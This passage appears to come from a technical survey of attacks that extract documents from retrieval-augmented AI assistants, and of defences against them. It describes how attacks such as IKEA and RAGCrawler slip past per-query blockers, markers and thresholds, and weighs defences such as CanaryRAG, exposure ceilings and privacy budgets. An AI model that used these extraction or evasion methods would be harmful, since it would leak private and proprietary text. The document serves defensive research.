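Yao and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on four collections of 1,000 documents, each with four language models. After 1,000 questions, RAGCrawler had made the retriever fetch 66.8% of the documents on average, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief. Planning helped most in the later stages. On a collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers, RAGCrawler and IKEA both needed about 210 questions to reach half the documents. RAGCrawler then reached 70% after 568 questions and IKEA after 1,231. On the other three collections, IKEA had not reached 70% after 5,000 questions.

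The language model that planned and wrote RAGCrawler's questions cost between 33 and 53 cents per collection. A detector that judged the intent behind each question flagged only 1.07% of them.

### Testing a substitute

Word overlap understates how much an attack like this extracts, and coverage overstates it. Similarity of meaning is also a poor measure, because two texts on the same subject score fairly high anyway. In Wang and colleagues' memory check, the model's answers scored 0.58 to 0.64 for similarity to the documents without access to the document store, and 0.66 to 0.79 with access.

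A better test is to build a second assistant from the collected answers and put the same questions to both. If the boiler firm's competitor can run an assistant that diagnoses faults as well as the original, the firm has lost what made its repair notes valuable, even if the answers are worded differently from the notes. The test questions should come from a source other than the attack, or the second assistant could pass by repeating the collected answers. The same language model should also be tested without a document store, to show how well it answers on its own.

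Wang and colleagues ran two such tests, with very different results. In the first, the substitute used answers collected from a medical store to name conditions from descriptions of symptoms. It was right 38% of the time, compared with 41% for the original system. Substitutes built from three earlier attacks scored between 5% and 17%. The paper does not report a score for the model without a store, but the 5% score suggests the model's own knowledge was not enough to reach 38%.

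The second test used 1,000 entries about Pokémon, a subject the model had little knowledge of. After 512 questions to a defended system, the substitute answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly. In a separate test without defences, the original scored 94%. According to the paper's abstract, the substitute performs close to the original, but only the medical result supports that.

Yao and colleagues built substitutes from the answers to 1,000 questions and tested them with 1,860 to 2,181 standard queries per collection. The table compares coverage with the share of those queries that each substitute answered at all.

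| Collection | IKEA: coverage | IKEA: queries answered | RAGCrawler: coverage | RAGCrawler: queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 research | 16.1% | 22.5% | 49.4% | 38.4% |
| Scientific papers | 51.3% | 1.8% | 66.1% | 38.1% |
| Consumer health | 50.3% | 42.2% | 79.7% | 52.6% |

On the scientific papers, IKEA reached half the documents, but its substitute refused almost every query. Yao and colleagues suggest that the attack concentrated on a limited part of the collection. An operator who looked only at coverage would have greatly overestimated the loss.

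RAGCrawler's substitutes were more useful but still left about half or more of the queries unanswered. Even queries with incorrect answers counted as answered. The researchers separately compared the substitutes' answers with the original system's for similarity of meaning, and RAGCrawler's scored between 0.59 and 0.70. The IKEA substitute that refused nearly everything scored 0.48, so the lower end of that range is not very impressive.

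### One secret from several small answers

IKEA and RAGCrawler are designed to collect as much of a store as possible, but an attacker may want only one fact. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, consider an insider who questions a workplace assistant about a document they have no permission to read. The assistant refuses a direct request, so the insider asks a series of mild questions whose answers each rule out some possibilities.

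Their paper adds a way to count how many answers this takes. Let H(S) be the attacker's uncertainty about the secret S, in bits. If there are N equally likely possibilities, H(S) is log₂ N. If an answer reveals at most b bits, the attacker needs at least

H(S) / b

answers. A nine-digit code has a billion possibilities, or about 30 bits, so finding it takes at least 30 yes-or-no answers. An output cap is no help here, because each answer can be a single word.

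The experimental evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Balashov and colleagues report that an attacker in one simulation reconstructed a 500-word confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns, but they give little detail about the report or how they measured accuracy. Their scenario also depends on the assistant fetching a document that the user isn't allowed to see. A retriever that enforced each user's permissions would prevent that.

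Permissions don't help when the user is allowed to see every answer. Suppose a competitor hears that one of the boiler firm's 64 landlord customers has received boilers with faulty gas valves, and wants to know which landlord it is. If all are equally likely, the competitor starts with 6 bits of uncertainty. The competitor asks the assistant the kinds of questions a technician would ask, and compares each answer with landlords' websites and public purchase notices.

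| What the competitor asks | What the assistant answers | Landlords still possible | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which boilers need the new valve check | One model only | 16 | 2 |
| Which years of that model | Those built in 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| Which depot holds the replacement valves | The northern depot | 2 | 1 |
| What kind of building the check is for | Flats with a shared flue | 1 | 1 |

Four answers are enough because some of them rule out more than half of the remaining landlords. Each answer is a single sentence that a technician might need. None contains a landlord's name, so a filter for customers' names would find nothing. The attack would have worked even if the firm had removed the names from its notes, because the competitor found the last piece of information elsewhere.

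### Whether the meaning is enough

Researchers disagree about whether to call this extraction. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attacker wants to rebuild the documents accurately, and that summaries and paraphrases cannot do this. A summary loses structure, order and technical detail that later processing can't reliably restore. The attacker also can't reliably tell a faithful summary from one that the model has partly invented. Xie and colleagues consider this a particular problem with literary works and technical documents. They add that asking for facts one at a time is extremely inefficient for large-scale reconstruction.

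They are right about novels. Someone who has asked a thousand questions about a Harry Potter book may know the whole plot but still doesn't have a copy of the text to sell. IKEA would recover very little by Xie and colleagues' definition, which counts a chunk as recovered only if the output is close to it in meaning and has a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. IKEA's average ROUGE-L scores in the table above are between 0.13 and 0.30.

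The argument is less convincing for a technical manual. The boiler firm's competitor could fix the boilers using paraphrased repair notes, as long as the notes kept the right pressures, part numbers and order of steps.

With medical or commercial facts, the wording hardly matters. A leaked diagnosis harms a patient just as much if the assistant rephrased it, and a rival can use a price list in any form. Wang and colleagues likewise consider a system's privacy or copyright compromised if the extracted knowledge lets another model perform comparably. The copyright claim is doubtful, since copyright generally protects a text's wording, not its facts, but trade-secret law can protect facts.

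Invented details remain a problem for the attacker. Asking about the same fact in several ways would expose some errors, but it would take more questions and would miss any error that the model repeats every time. The substitute tests reflect such errors, because a wrong fact in the new store can produce a wrong answer. In the medical test, errors and gaps together lowered the substitute's score by only three percentage points.

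The disagreement is partly about which threat to defend against. Xie and colleagues say their defence, CanaryRAG, aims to prevent large-scale reconstruction and does not guarantee the privacy of any individual fact. They tested it against RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG, which both prompt the system for copies of its documents, but not against IKEA. A publisher could reasonably judge a defence by how much text still leaks word for word, but a hospital would need to know whether someone could still learn a patient's diagnosis.

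## Defences that examine one exchange at a time

Most published defences against extraction are single-exchange defences, which judge one query and its answer without regard to earlier ones. An operator can add one to an existing assistant without keeping any record of its users. But an attacker can send many queries, so a defence that stops nearly all of them may still let out a lot of text. If 2% of an attacker's queries succeed, the expected number of leaks in 1,000 queries is

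1,000 × 0.02 = 20

The chance that all 1,000 fail is less than two in a billion. If the boiler firm's assistant reproduced all four fetched chunks each time, 20 leaks would give away up to 80 chunks, or 8% of the repair notes. A cap of 100 tokens would reduce that to 2,000 tokens, less than 1% of the notes, but only if the defence also blocked requests to continue. Eleven such requests after each leak would bring the total back to 24,000 tokens.

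### Measuring what a defence prevents

In their 2026 benchmark, Qi and colleagues ran six attacks against four single-exchange defences, using stores of patient–doctor conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon descriptions. Three of the attacks, CopyBreakRAG, DGEA and IKEA, use earlier results to choose the next query. The other three are simpler. RandText sends random sentences from a language model, RandToken sends strings of random tokens, and RandEmb sends strings whose vectors resemble those of Wikipedia sentences. Every attack except IKEA adds the same command to copy the fetched text, so differences among those five come from how they search.

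The benchmark scores retrieval and generation separately, because a defence may affect only one of them. If R<sub>t</sub> is the set of chunks that the system fetches for query t, the retrieval score after T queries is

|R<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ R<sub>T</sub>| / (|R<sub>1</sub>| + … + |R<sub>T</sub>|)

The retrieval score is the number of distinct chunks divided by total fetches, the same measure of repetition as before. The generation score is the average similarity between the fetched chunks and the answers, in wording (ROUGE-L) or in meaning (the closeness of their vectors). The combined score is the number of distinct chunks that the answers reproduced closely enough, divided by total fetches. Suppose 50 queries to the boiler assistant fetch 200 chunks, of which 60 are distinct, and the answers reproduce 30 of them. The retrieval score is 30% and the combined score is 15%.

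Qi and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of queries that fetch something from the store and get an informative answer. This rate matters most for IKEA because the answers it elicits blend several chunks and therefore score low on copying.

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks of 200 queries each on newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They found that total leakage was close to the share of queries that triggered a leak multiplied by the share of fetches that returned a new chunk. For example, when they used Pirates of the RAG against Gemini 3 Flash and a store of Enron emails, every query triggered a leak and 88.4% of the possible fetches returned new chunks. The attack obtained 88.3% of the maximum that 200 queries could have fetched.

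A defence that halves either factor therefore halves what each query yields. The attacker can respond by sending at least twice as many queries, as with a lower output cap.

### Blocking suspicious queries

A query blocker is a language model that checks each query for attempts to extract documents. If it flags a query, the system rejects that query before searching. In the benchmark, the blocker stopped most queries from the five attacks that contain a command to copy.

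IKEA got past the blocker because each question in the attack looks ordinary by itself. The bad intent would be visible only across the whole series, which the blocker never examines.

Zhang and colleagues report results for a similar detector, built on GPT-4.1 mini and protecting a store of financial questions and answers. Without the detector, the six attacks obtained between 7.3% and 57.5% of the maximum that 200 queries could retrieve. With it, five of them obtained less than 1% and RAG-Thief obtained 2.0%, which is equivalent to four of the 200 queries each leaking a full set of new chunks.

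IKEA was among the attacks that fell below 1%, which seems to contradict the benchmark. However, Zhang and colleagues describe every attack as search text joined to an instruction to reproduce chunks, and the original IKEA has no such instruction. If their version included one, the detector could have recognised it.

They then disguised the copying request as a different kind of task. With the detector still running, the attacks obtained between 11.3% and 59.6%. Adding a check that blocked answers too similar to the fetched text reduced this to between 3.2% and 30.0%. A detector's leak rate therefore depends on which wordings the attacker has found so far. It may be 2% for the first few hundred queries and far higher for the rest, because the attacker can reuse a successful wording in every later query.

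Coşğun and colleagues tested a general moderation model, Meta's Llama Guard 3, on the five targets from their SNAPRAG experiments. The guard checked the full prompt, including the fetched chunks, before the assistant's model received it, and then checked the answer. Blocked queries still counted towards the attacker's limit of 1,000 or 2,000.

| Store | SNAPRAG queries blocked | Chunks recovered without the guard | Chunks recovered with the guard |
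|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia passages | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Mixed subjects | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| COVID-19 research | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Scientific papers | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Even on the Wikipedia store, where the guard blocked two in five queries, SNAPRAG recovered half of the chunks. RAG-Thief recovered 55.9% there, almost the same as the 56.2% it recovered without the guard.

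Llama Guard sorts unsafe text into 14 categories of harm, and none of them is document extraction. The closest are privacy and intellectual property, which together accounted for about a fifth of the unsafe verdicts across the five stores. On the biomedical passages, four in five verdicts were for specialised advice. On the Wikipedia passages, half were for hate, probably because many articles cover historical conflicts and protected groups. The verdicts seem to have depended largely on what the documents were about. The guard might therefore also block an honest user whose question fetched the same passages, but the test included no honest users.

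### A minimum similarity for fetched chunks

A similarity threshold removes any fetched chunk whose similarity to the query falls below a minimum, so a query with no close match returns no chunks. The benchmark uses cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher for texts closer in meaning.

Qi and colleagues raised the threshold in steps. Values up to 0 had no effect because nearly all the scores were already positive. At 0.3, the retrieval scores of DGEA and the three random attacks dropped noticeably, while those of CopyBreakRAG and IKEA, whose queries stay close to the store's subject matter, dropped much less. At 0.5 and 0.7, nearly every attack scored close to zero.

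Those higher settings also make the assistant less useful. Recall, the share of relevant chunks that a search finds, fell sharply as the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7. At the boiler firm, a technician who types only three words about a dead boiler might get no repair note. Similarity scores also run higher with some embedding models than with others, so an operator can't simply copy the benchmark's 0.3 and would have to measure how its own users' questions score.

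Qi and colleagues also ran every attack with queries that were kept dissimilar, a change that had barely helped CopyBreakRAG. The table gives the average percentage retrieval scores across the four stores.

| Attack | No defence | No defence, varied queries | Threshold | Threshold, varied queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | 11.7 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| RandToken | 20.3 | 25.1 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
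| RandEmb | 56.9 | 71.8 | 28.7 | 36.8 |
| DGEA | 60.9 | 67.2 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| CopyBreakRAG | 26.5 | 27.7 | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| IKEA | 24.5 | 35.5 | 31.3 | 36.5 |

Varying the queries helped every attack, with or without the threshold. RandEmb gained the most, 14.9 points without the threshold and 8.1 with it. The threshold compares each query with the stored documents, not with the attacker's previous queries, so it can't distinguish a varied series from a repetitive one.

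IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3% when the threshold was on, but this does not necessarily mean that more chunks leaked. The score is a share of the chunks fetched, so it can rise if the threshold removes more repeats than new chunks. IKEA also changes its questions when the answers are poor, which may have moved it on to new subjects sooner.

The results were similar in other languages. On a Chinese and a Vietnamese medical store, the threshold cut DGEA's retrieval scores from 51.0% to 29.0% and from 39.5% to 19.5%, respectively, but lowered IKEA's by only about two percentage points.

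Over a thousand queries, a moderate retrieval threshold mostly blocks those the attacker would have wasted anyway. If an honest question can retrieve a chunk, an attacker can still retrieve it by asking something similar.

### An instruction not to reveal the text

An operator can also add a rule to the standing instructions telling the model not to disclose raw or private text from the documents. In the benchmark, this reduced both copying and the success rate for most attacks. IKEA was again the exception, because its questions rarely prompt the model to refuse.

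The rule did far less in an earlier test by Qi and colleagues, the Harvard-led group that attacked custom GPTs. They told Llama 3 8B, a small open model, not to repeat anything from the fetched text, then sent it their usual copying request:

| Defence | Reconstruction rate | Word overlap (ROUGE-L, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.88% | 91.29 |
| Instruction not to repeat | 87.57% | 91.13 |
| Changed position encoding | 58.03% | 71.29 |
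| Both | 52.34% | 67.25 |

(The researchers define the reconstruction rate as a share of the whole store, but their 230 questions could not have fetched 89% of 1,569,000 words. The figures are probably shares of the text that the system fetched.)

The changed position encoding came from an experiment that varied where the copying request appeared in the prompt. The researchers placed the request in each of the 15 gaps between 16 fetched chunks and found that the model copied most when it was near the beginning or end and least when it was towards the middle. They inferred that the model gives instructions extra weight because of their position. Their remedy, PINE, makes the model treat the user's query and the fetched documents as one unordered group, separate from the operator's instructions, so that a command in the user's message no longer gets extra weight for coming last.

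PINE has the strongest result of any change to the model itself, but few operators could use it. It alters how the model calculates attention (how much each part of the text influences the rest), which requires access to the model's internals. A company that rents a model through a programming interface doesn't have that access.

With both measures, the attacker still obtained more than half of the text, so copying as much as without them would take about 1.7 times as many queries. Newer models may follow a rule against disclosure more reliably, but SECRET's results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that an attacker who keeps rewording the request can eventually get around it.

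### Forced summaries

The operator can tell the model to summarise the fetched chunks and include only what the question requires, instead of telling it not to disclose them. If nothing in the chunks is relevant to the query, the answer should be empty.

This reduced the generation scores of all six attacks in the benchmark, including IKEA's, though the size of the effect varied widely. RandToken's word overlap fell from 100% to 4.2% on the Vietnamese medical store but only from 60.7% to 36.1% on the Chinese one. Its retrieval scores did not change, because the model still received the same chunks and only their wording in the answer was different.

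Xie and colleagues ran a much longer test, with up to 1,500 attack attempts on each of three 500-chunk stores. They used a stricter form of the defence, which replaces the chunks with summaries before the main model writes its answer. Pirates of the RAG still recovered between 43% and 76% of the chunks, and RAG-Thief between 10% and 65%. Their test for a recovered chunk was strict, so many of the summaries must have kept much of the original text, which is plausible for short passages because they leave little to cut.

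Summaries also make answers to honest users somewhat worse. On the medical store, similarity to expert answers fell from 0.517 to 0.485. Zhang and colleagues also found that a summariser reduced leakage but made answers less faithful to the documents. Among the systems they compared, those with more faithful answers generally leaked more.

An operator can go further and rewrite every document in the store in advance, keeping the content but avoiding the original wording. Qi and colleagues tested this approach with SAGE. Of the generation-stage defences they compared on the Harry Potter and Pokémon stores, SAGE reduced similarity of meaning the most, but only to an average of 53.1%.

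SAGE protects the exact wording over any number of queries, because the system never fetches the original text. It does not protect the facts, which the rewritten repair notes would have to keep to be useful to technicians.

Qi and colleagues consider rewriting impractical at scale. They estimate that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days. Their estimates work out at roughly $1 to $12 per 1,000 documents, which is very little for a small store like the boiler firm's. The firm would spend far more on checking that every pressure and part number had survived.

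### Markers that reveal copying

CanaryRAG, which Xie and colleagues published in April 2026, uses markers to detect copying. After each search, the software inserts random strings of characters into the fetched chunks. These markers mean nothing, so a model leaves them out when it answers an ordinary question but tends to include them when it copies a chunk. The software holds back each small piece of the answer until it has checked the next one, and stops the answer if a marker appears.

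An attacker who knows about the markers may try to keep them out of the answer, so CanaryRAG also runs a second check. While the assistant prepares its answer, a smaller model receives the user's query, one of the marked chunks and an instruction to reproduce the markers. The smaller model reproduces them when the query is ordinary. If it reproduces too few, something in the query has probably interfered, and the system treats the query as an attack.

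CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of ordinary extraction attempts on the medical assistant, and 94.1% and 95.6% of two kinds of attack designed to evade it. Without the second check, it would have detected only 51.8% and 23.4% of those evasive attacks. It raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of legitimate queries, depending on the store, and the quality of the answers hardly changed.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much leaked if the attacker could continue after every detection. The table gives the share of each 500-chunk store that the attacks recovered in up to 1,500 attempts.

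| Store | Attack | No defence | Summaries | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Pirates of the RAG | 97.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Medical conversations | RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 65.4% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia passages | Pirates of the RAG | 78.4% | 67.0% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia passages | RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Biomedical passages | Pirates of the RAG | 71.0% | 43.0% | 0.4% |
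| Biomedical passages | RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 29.4% | 0.2% |

This is the best result for any single-exchange defence over more than a thousand queries, even though the attacker was given ten prompts on the store's subject to start with. In the worst case, RAG-Thief on Wikipedia passages, the attacker still extracted 44 of 500 chunks, and CanaryRAG's advantage over summaries was smaller than the margins of error.

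Markers suit an assistant with a low output cap better than a filter that looks for long copied passages, since short answers can fall below the filter's minimum length. Placement matters, though, because a 100-token answer that copies the middle of a 300-token chunk would miss a marker at the chunk's edge. CanaryRAG puts markers at the start of sentences, so even a short copied passage should include one. In the researchers' own comparison, sentence-start markers caught 94.1% of evasive attacks, compared with 88.4% for markers between chunks.

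The false-alarm rate might be higher at a firm whose staff need exact wording. If a technician asked for a safety procedure word for word, the assistant would have to copy the chunk, and the marker could appear in the answer to a legitimate request. Xie and colleagues assume that people with legitimate reasons to quote mostly quote public documents such as statutes, which don't need this protection.

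### When suspending the account changes the sum

An attacker can expect 20 leaks from 1,000 queries only if they can keep sending queries after each failure. If the system suspends the account when it detects an attack, the attacker cannot send most of those queries.

Let d be the chance that the detector flags an attacking query, and suppose the system suspends the account at the m-th flag. The expected number of attacking queries that get through before then is

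m × (1 − d) / d

When d is 98% and the first flag suspends the account, the formula gives 0.02 successful queries per account, or about one for every 49 accounts. The table applies it to the detectors described above.

| Detector | Chance of a flag per query | Get through in 1,000 queries, no suspension | Get through before the first flag | Get through before the third flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
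| The 2% example | 98% | 20 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| CanaryRAG, evasive attack | 94.1% | 59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard, Wikipedia passages | 40.8% | 592 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama Guard, scientific papers | 1.2% | 988 | 82 | 247 |

Suspending a user at the first flag can make even a mediocre detector useful. SNAPRAG copied half of the Wikipedia store despite Llama Guard, but if the first flag had ended the run, only one or two queries would have got through on average. Suspension would have helped much less on the scientific papers, where 82 queries would have got through. SNAPRAG needed only 208 queries to recover half of that store without a defence, so 82 could still copy a large part of it.

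The operator must also consider honest users, who accumulate false alarms. At CanaryRAG's highest false-alarm rate, 0.15%, someone who sends 1,000 honest queries would trigger 1.5 false alarms on average. Suspending accounts at the first flag would lock out 78% of such users, suspending them at the third would lock out 19%, and waiting for the tenth would lock out about four in a million. An evasive attacker would get only 0.6 queries through on average before the tenth flag, so the operator loses little by waiting when the detector is this accurate.

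Xie and colleagues propose a rule of this kind, which suspends a user who is flagged a set number of times within a set number of recent queries. They argue that an operator could raise the number of flags required if false alarms were more common in practice than in their tests. They calculated the rule's effect on honest users but did not run it against an attacker.

The formula also assumes that the detector's misses are random, so that an attacker who gets one query through will probably fail with the next. This assumption is wrong if the attacker finds a kind of query the detector always misses. IKEA's ordinary questions passed the benchmark's query blocker, and they would probably not trigger CanaryRAG's markers either, because they do not ask the model to copy anything. For such queries d is close to zero, so the attacker's account would stay open even if the system suspended users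 at the first flag.

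## Defences that keep count across queries and accounts

Each question in the IKEA attack looks ordinary on its own, so an operator can recognise the attack only by adding up what the answers have disclosed. A cumulative defence keeps a record across queries, sessions or accounts and acts on the total.

The total that matters is the number of different chunks disclosed. If S<sub>i</sub> is the set of chunks disclosed to account i, then n accounts that share their answers have covered

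|S<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ S<sub>n</sub>| / M

of a store of M chunks. Counting messages gives only a rough idea of this figure. In the SNAPRAG tests by Coşğun and colleagues, half of a 1,000-chunk store took anywhere from 208 to 997 queries.

An operator could limit the total amount extracted with a ceiling on the chunks each account receives, a filter on accumulated output, a detector of suspicious query patterns, or a privacy budget. Researchers have tested privacy budgets on RAG systems, though mostly against attackers who want to know whether a document is in the store. Pattern detection has a track record against the theft of machine-learning models, but a search found no published test of it, the ceiling or the accumulated-output filter against RAG extraction, so those three are still proposals. Counting across queries also gets little attention in the literature. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*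 (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts RAG defences by the stage at which they act (retrieval, reranking, generation or tracing a fault to its source), and none of these categories depends on counting across queries.

### How permitted totals exposed individual records

Database designers met the same problem in the 1970s. A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as the average pay of a firm's engineers, but is supposed to keep each person's record confidential. The simplest protection, which InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* calls query size restriction, is to refuse any question that matches too few records. Questions that match nearly all the records are also refused, because a user could otherwise subtract the answer from the total for the whole database.

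Suppose a payroll database refuses to give totals for fewer than ten people, and a user knows that only one of the firm's 30 engineers works in Lyon. The user asks for the total pay of all engineers and receives €1,500,000, then asks for the total pay of the 29 engineers outside Lyon and receives €1,448,000. Both queries satisfy the rule, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the Lyon engineer's salary, €52,000.

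In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that this weakness was general. A tracker is a description of a group, such as "engineers outside Lyon", that lets a user work out a forbidden answer from permitted ones. They proved that trackers could almost always expose the small groups the rule was meant to protect, although many designers had believed the rule was enough.

Some later remedies required a record of past queries, including two that Adam and Wortmann (1989) cover in their survey of the field. Overlap control refuses a query if its group shares too many records with an earlier query's group, which would have stopped the second payroll question. Auditing keeps a log and checks whether each new answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose someone. Both fail if each user has a separate log and two colleagues ask one question each.

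Denning also proposed calculating each statistic from a random sample of the matching records, which needed no log. The user can't control exactly which records enter the answer, so subtracting one answer from another gives unreliable results. Differential privacy, the basis of the privacy budgets below, also relies on randomness, but adds a way to measure how much protection remains after many answers.

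A RAG attacker has an easier job than the payroll attacker, since the answers contain the documents' text or facts and need only collecting.

### A ceiling on the chunks each account receives

The most direct defence is an exposure record, a list of the chunks the system has fetched for each account. Before adding fetched chunks to the prompt, the system checks which ones are new to the account and leaves those out if they would take the account past its limit. It can still use chunks already on the list, so a technician who has reached the limit keeps access to every repair note they have already consulted.

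The record counts a chunk as disclosed as soon as it enters the prompt, so any text that a continuation prompt extracts from it has already been counted. The output cap and the wording of the question or answer do not affect the count. An IKEA question that retrieves four new chunks uses as much of the allowance as a command to copy the same four.

Suppose the boiler firm sets a ceiling of 100 distinct chunks per account on its store of 1,000. One account can then obtain at most a tenth of the store, no matter how many queries it sends or how well they are chosen. But ten accounts could together obtain all 1,000 chunks. If each received 100 chunks at random, their selections would overlap and together cover about 65% of the store. Dividing up the subjects in advance, with one account used for gas valves and another for control boards, could increase that share.

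A ceiling low enough to stop a group of attackers alone would be too low for ordinary work. To keep ten cooperating accounts within 100 chunks in total, the firm would have to limit each account to ten, which an honest technician could use up in three questions.

Even a ceiling of 100 may inconvenience some people. At four chunks per search, 25 questions on unrelated faults would use it up, even if each answer drew on only one sentence. The firm could keep the record for a few months without enforcing a ceiling, then set one above what nearly all its technicians use. It would also need to decide how often the allowance renews. If the allowance of 100 chunks renewed every month, one patient attacker could copy the whole store in ten months.

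If a defence limits how many chunks an account can retrieve, the amount of text this allows depends on how much the chunks overlap. When each 300-token chunk shares half its text with the next, 100 consecutive chunks contain about 15,000 distinct tokens, compared with 30,000 when chunks share no text. Limiting distinct tokens instead avoids this difference. Re-indexing can also reset the count. If the firm splits its documents into chunks again and gives every chunk a new identifier, the old records no longer match, and every account, including an attacker's, gets a fresh allowance. Recording which positions in the original documents each account has retrieved would prevent this.

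### A filter on accumulated output

An exposure record overstates what leaked, because the model may have used little of what the retriever fetched. An operator can measure how much text actually left the system by comparing the answers with the stored documents. Filters that make this comparison one answer at a time can miss text copied in small pieces. The boiler firm's limit of 150 copied words in a row, for example, would miss it if a low output cap kept each answer shorter than that.

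A cumulative version of the filter marks the position of every stored passage that has appeared in any answer to the account. If one answer reproduces 80 words of a repair note and the next reproduces the following 80, the marks form a 160-word run, and the filter stops the second answer. The order of the answers and the time between them don't matter, so waiting a week or starting a new conversation would not help the attacker.

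This requires little storage. A full record with one bit for each of the store's 200,000 words takes 25 kilobytes per account, or 250 megabytes for 10,000 accounts. Matching each answer to the store takes more work, and the software must hold back text until it finishes the check. CanaryRAG, the marker-based defence by Xie and colleagues, already holds back text this way within a single answer. An operator could also count CanaryRAG's markers over an account's whole history.

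This filter measures only copied wording, so it would mark little when answers are paraphrased, like those IKEA collects, or written in another language. Lowering the minimum match length would catch more paraphrases that keep part of the original wording, but it would also mark the standard phrases and part numbers that any correct answer has to repeat.

Like CanaryRAG's markers, the filter may stop people with good reasons to quote, such as a technician who asks for a safety procedure one step at a time. A publisher might accept that drawback. The boiler firm could exempt safety notes, or set the limit by document, so that an account may copy one procedure in full but not forty.

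Together, the two records give a range for the loss. If an account has received 90 chunks but its answers have reproduced text from only 15, the verbatim loss is close to 15 chunks, and facts may have leaked from up to 90.

### Suspicious patterns in the queries

Instead of measuring disclosure, an operator can look for accounts that query the system as an extractor would. The most developed work on this concerns model theft, in which an attacker sends many inputs to a paid classifier and trains an imitation on its answers.

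PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published in 2019, detects attempts to steal a classifier by querying it. It measures how far each new input is from the nearest earlier input that the classifier put in the same category. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many attacks generate their inputs in regular steps from a few starting examples, so their distances don't follow this curve. PRADA raises an alarm when an account's distances depart too far from it. In its developers' tests, PRADA detected the model-theft attacks then known without false alarms, but an attacker who knows the method can add filler inputs to restore the bell curve.

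Another detector, *SEAT* (2021), looks for pairs of unusually similar inputs from one account and closes accounts that send too many. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring total disclosure. Its monitor estimates how much of a model an account's queries have revealed, partly from how much of the range of possible inputs they have covered, and it can do the same for several accounts acting together.

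These detectors protect models, so their results do not transfer directly to document stores. PRADA's measure could work on the vectors of RAG queries, and it would probably flag RAG-Thief's long guessed passages, each built from the last answer. IKEA would be harder to detect because its questions cover varied subjects in ordinary language. A new technician learning the whole product line might ask a similarly broad range of questions.

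Unlike a classifier's owner, a RAG operator also knows which chunks each query fetched. The number of distinct chunks an account has fetched is a better sign of extraction than the share of fetched chunks that are new to the account, which is another reason to use the exposure record. In theory, that share is higher for an extractor, who keeps finding new material, than for an honest user, who returns to the same notes. On a small store it can mislead, because even SNAPRAG's most successful runs fetched mostly repeats.

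Filler queries make pattern detection harder, but they also count towards any daily limit. If every real query needs one harmless query to disguise it, a run of 500 queries becomes 1,000. Pattern detection and daily limits therefore work better together than alone.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Suppose the boiler firm's assistant has 10,000 accounts, of which five belong to extractors. A detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of extractors, and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag

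5 × 0.99 ≈ 5 extractors

and

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 innocent users.

Fewer than one in twenty flagged accounts belongs to an extractor, because honest users outnumber attackers by about 2,000 to one. Even a small error rate among honest users therefore produces far more false alarms than correct ones. To reduce the false alarms to about one, the firm would need to cut that rate from 1% to 0.01%. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest accounts, which a laboratory test seldom has.

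A second detector run on the flagged accounts would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes. For example, a trainer who browses the entire repair collection to prepare a course would look suspicious to both. If the second detector were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about one innocent user would remain flagged.

Suspending every flagged account would therefore punish about 100 customers to stop five attackers. The firm could do less harm to wrongly flagged customers by giving flagged accounts a lower limit on new chunks until someone has reviewed their logs. Most of the 100 would continue to consult familiar repair notes and might never notice the limit, while an extractor, who depends on new chunks, would be slowed immediately. But an extractor who splits the work over several accounts is harder to detect, because each account then supplies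 only a fraction of the evidence.

### A privacy budget for the answers

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the answers can reveal about any one document. A system adds randomness to its answers so that each would be almost as likely if that document were missing from the store. Let D and D′ be two stores that differ in one document, and let A be the system's randomised answer. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible answers,

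Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, a document's presence can make an answer at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 10, it can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely.

The advantage over an informal rule is that the losses from several answers add up in a known way. By simple addition, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 spend a total of 10. A theorem called advanced composition gives a lower figure if the operator accepts a small additional δ. For T answers the total is at most

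ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e<sup>ε</sup> − 1)

With T = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is about 4.8 and the second about 1.05, so the total is about 5.9.

That saving disappears at the budgets that RAG researchers use. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, notes that advanced composition is no better than simple addition once ε per answer reaches about 0.69, because the second term alone is then at least Tε. Even the best possible general bound soon gives almost no improvement:

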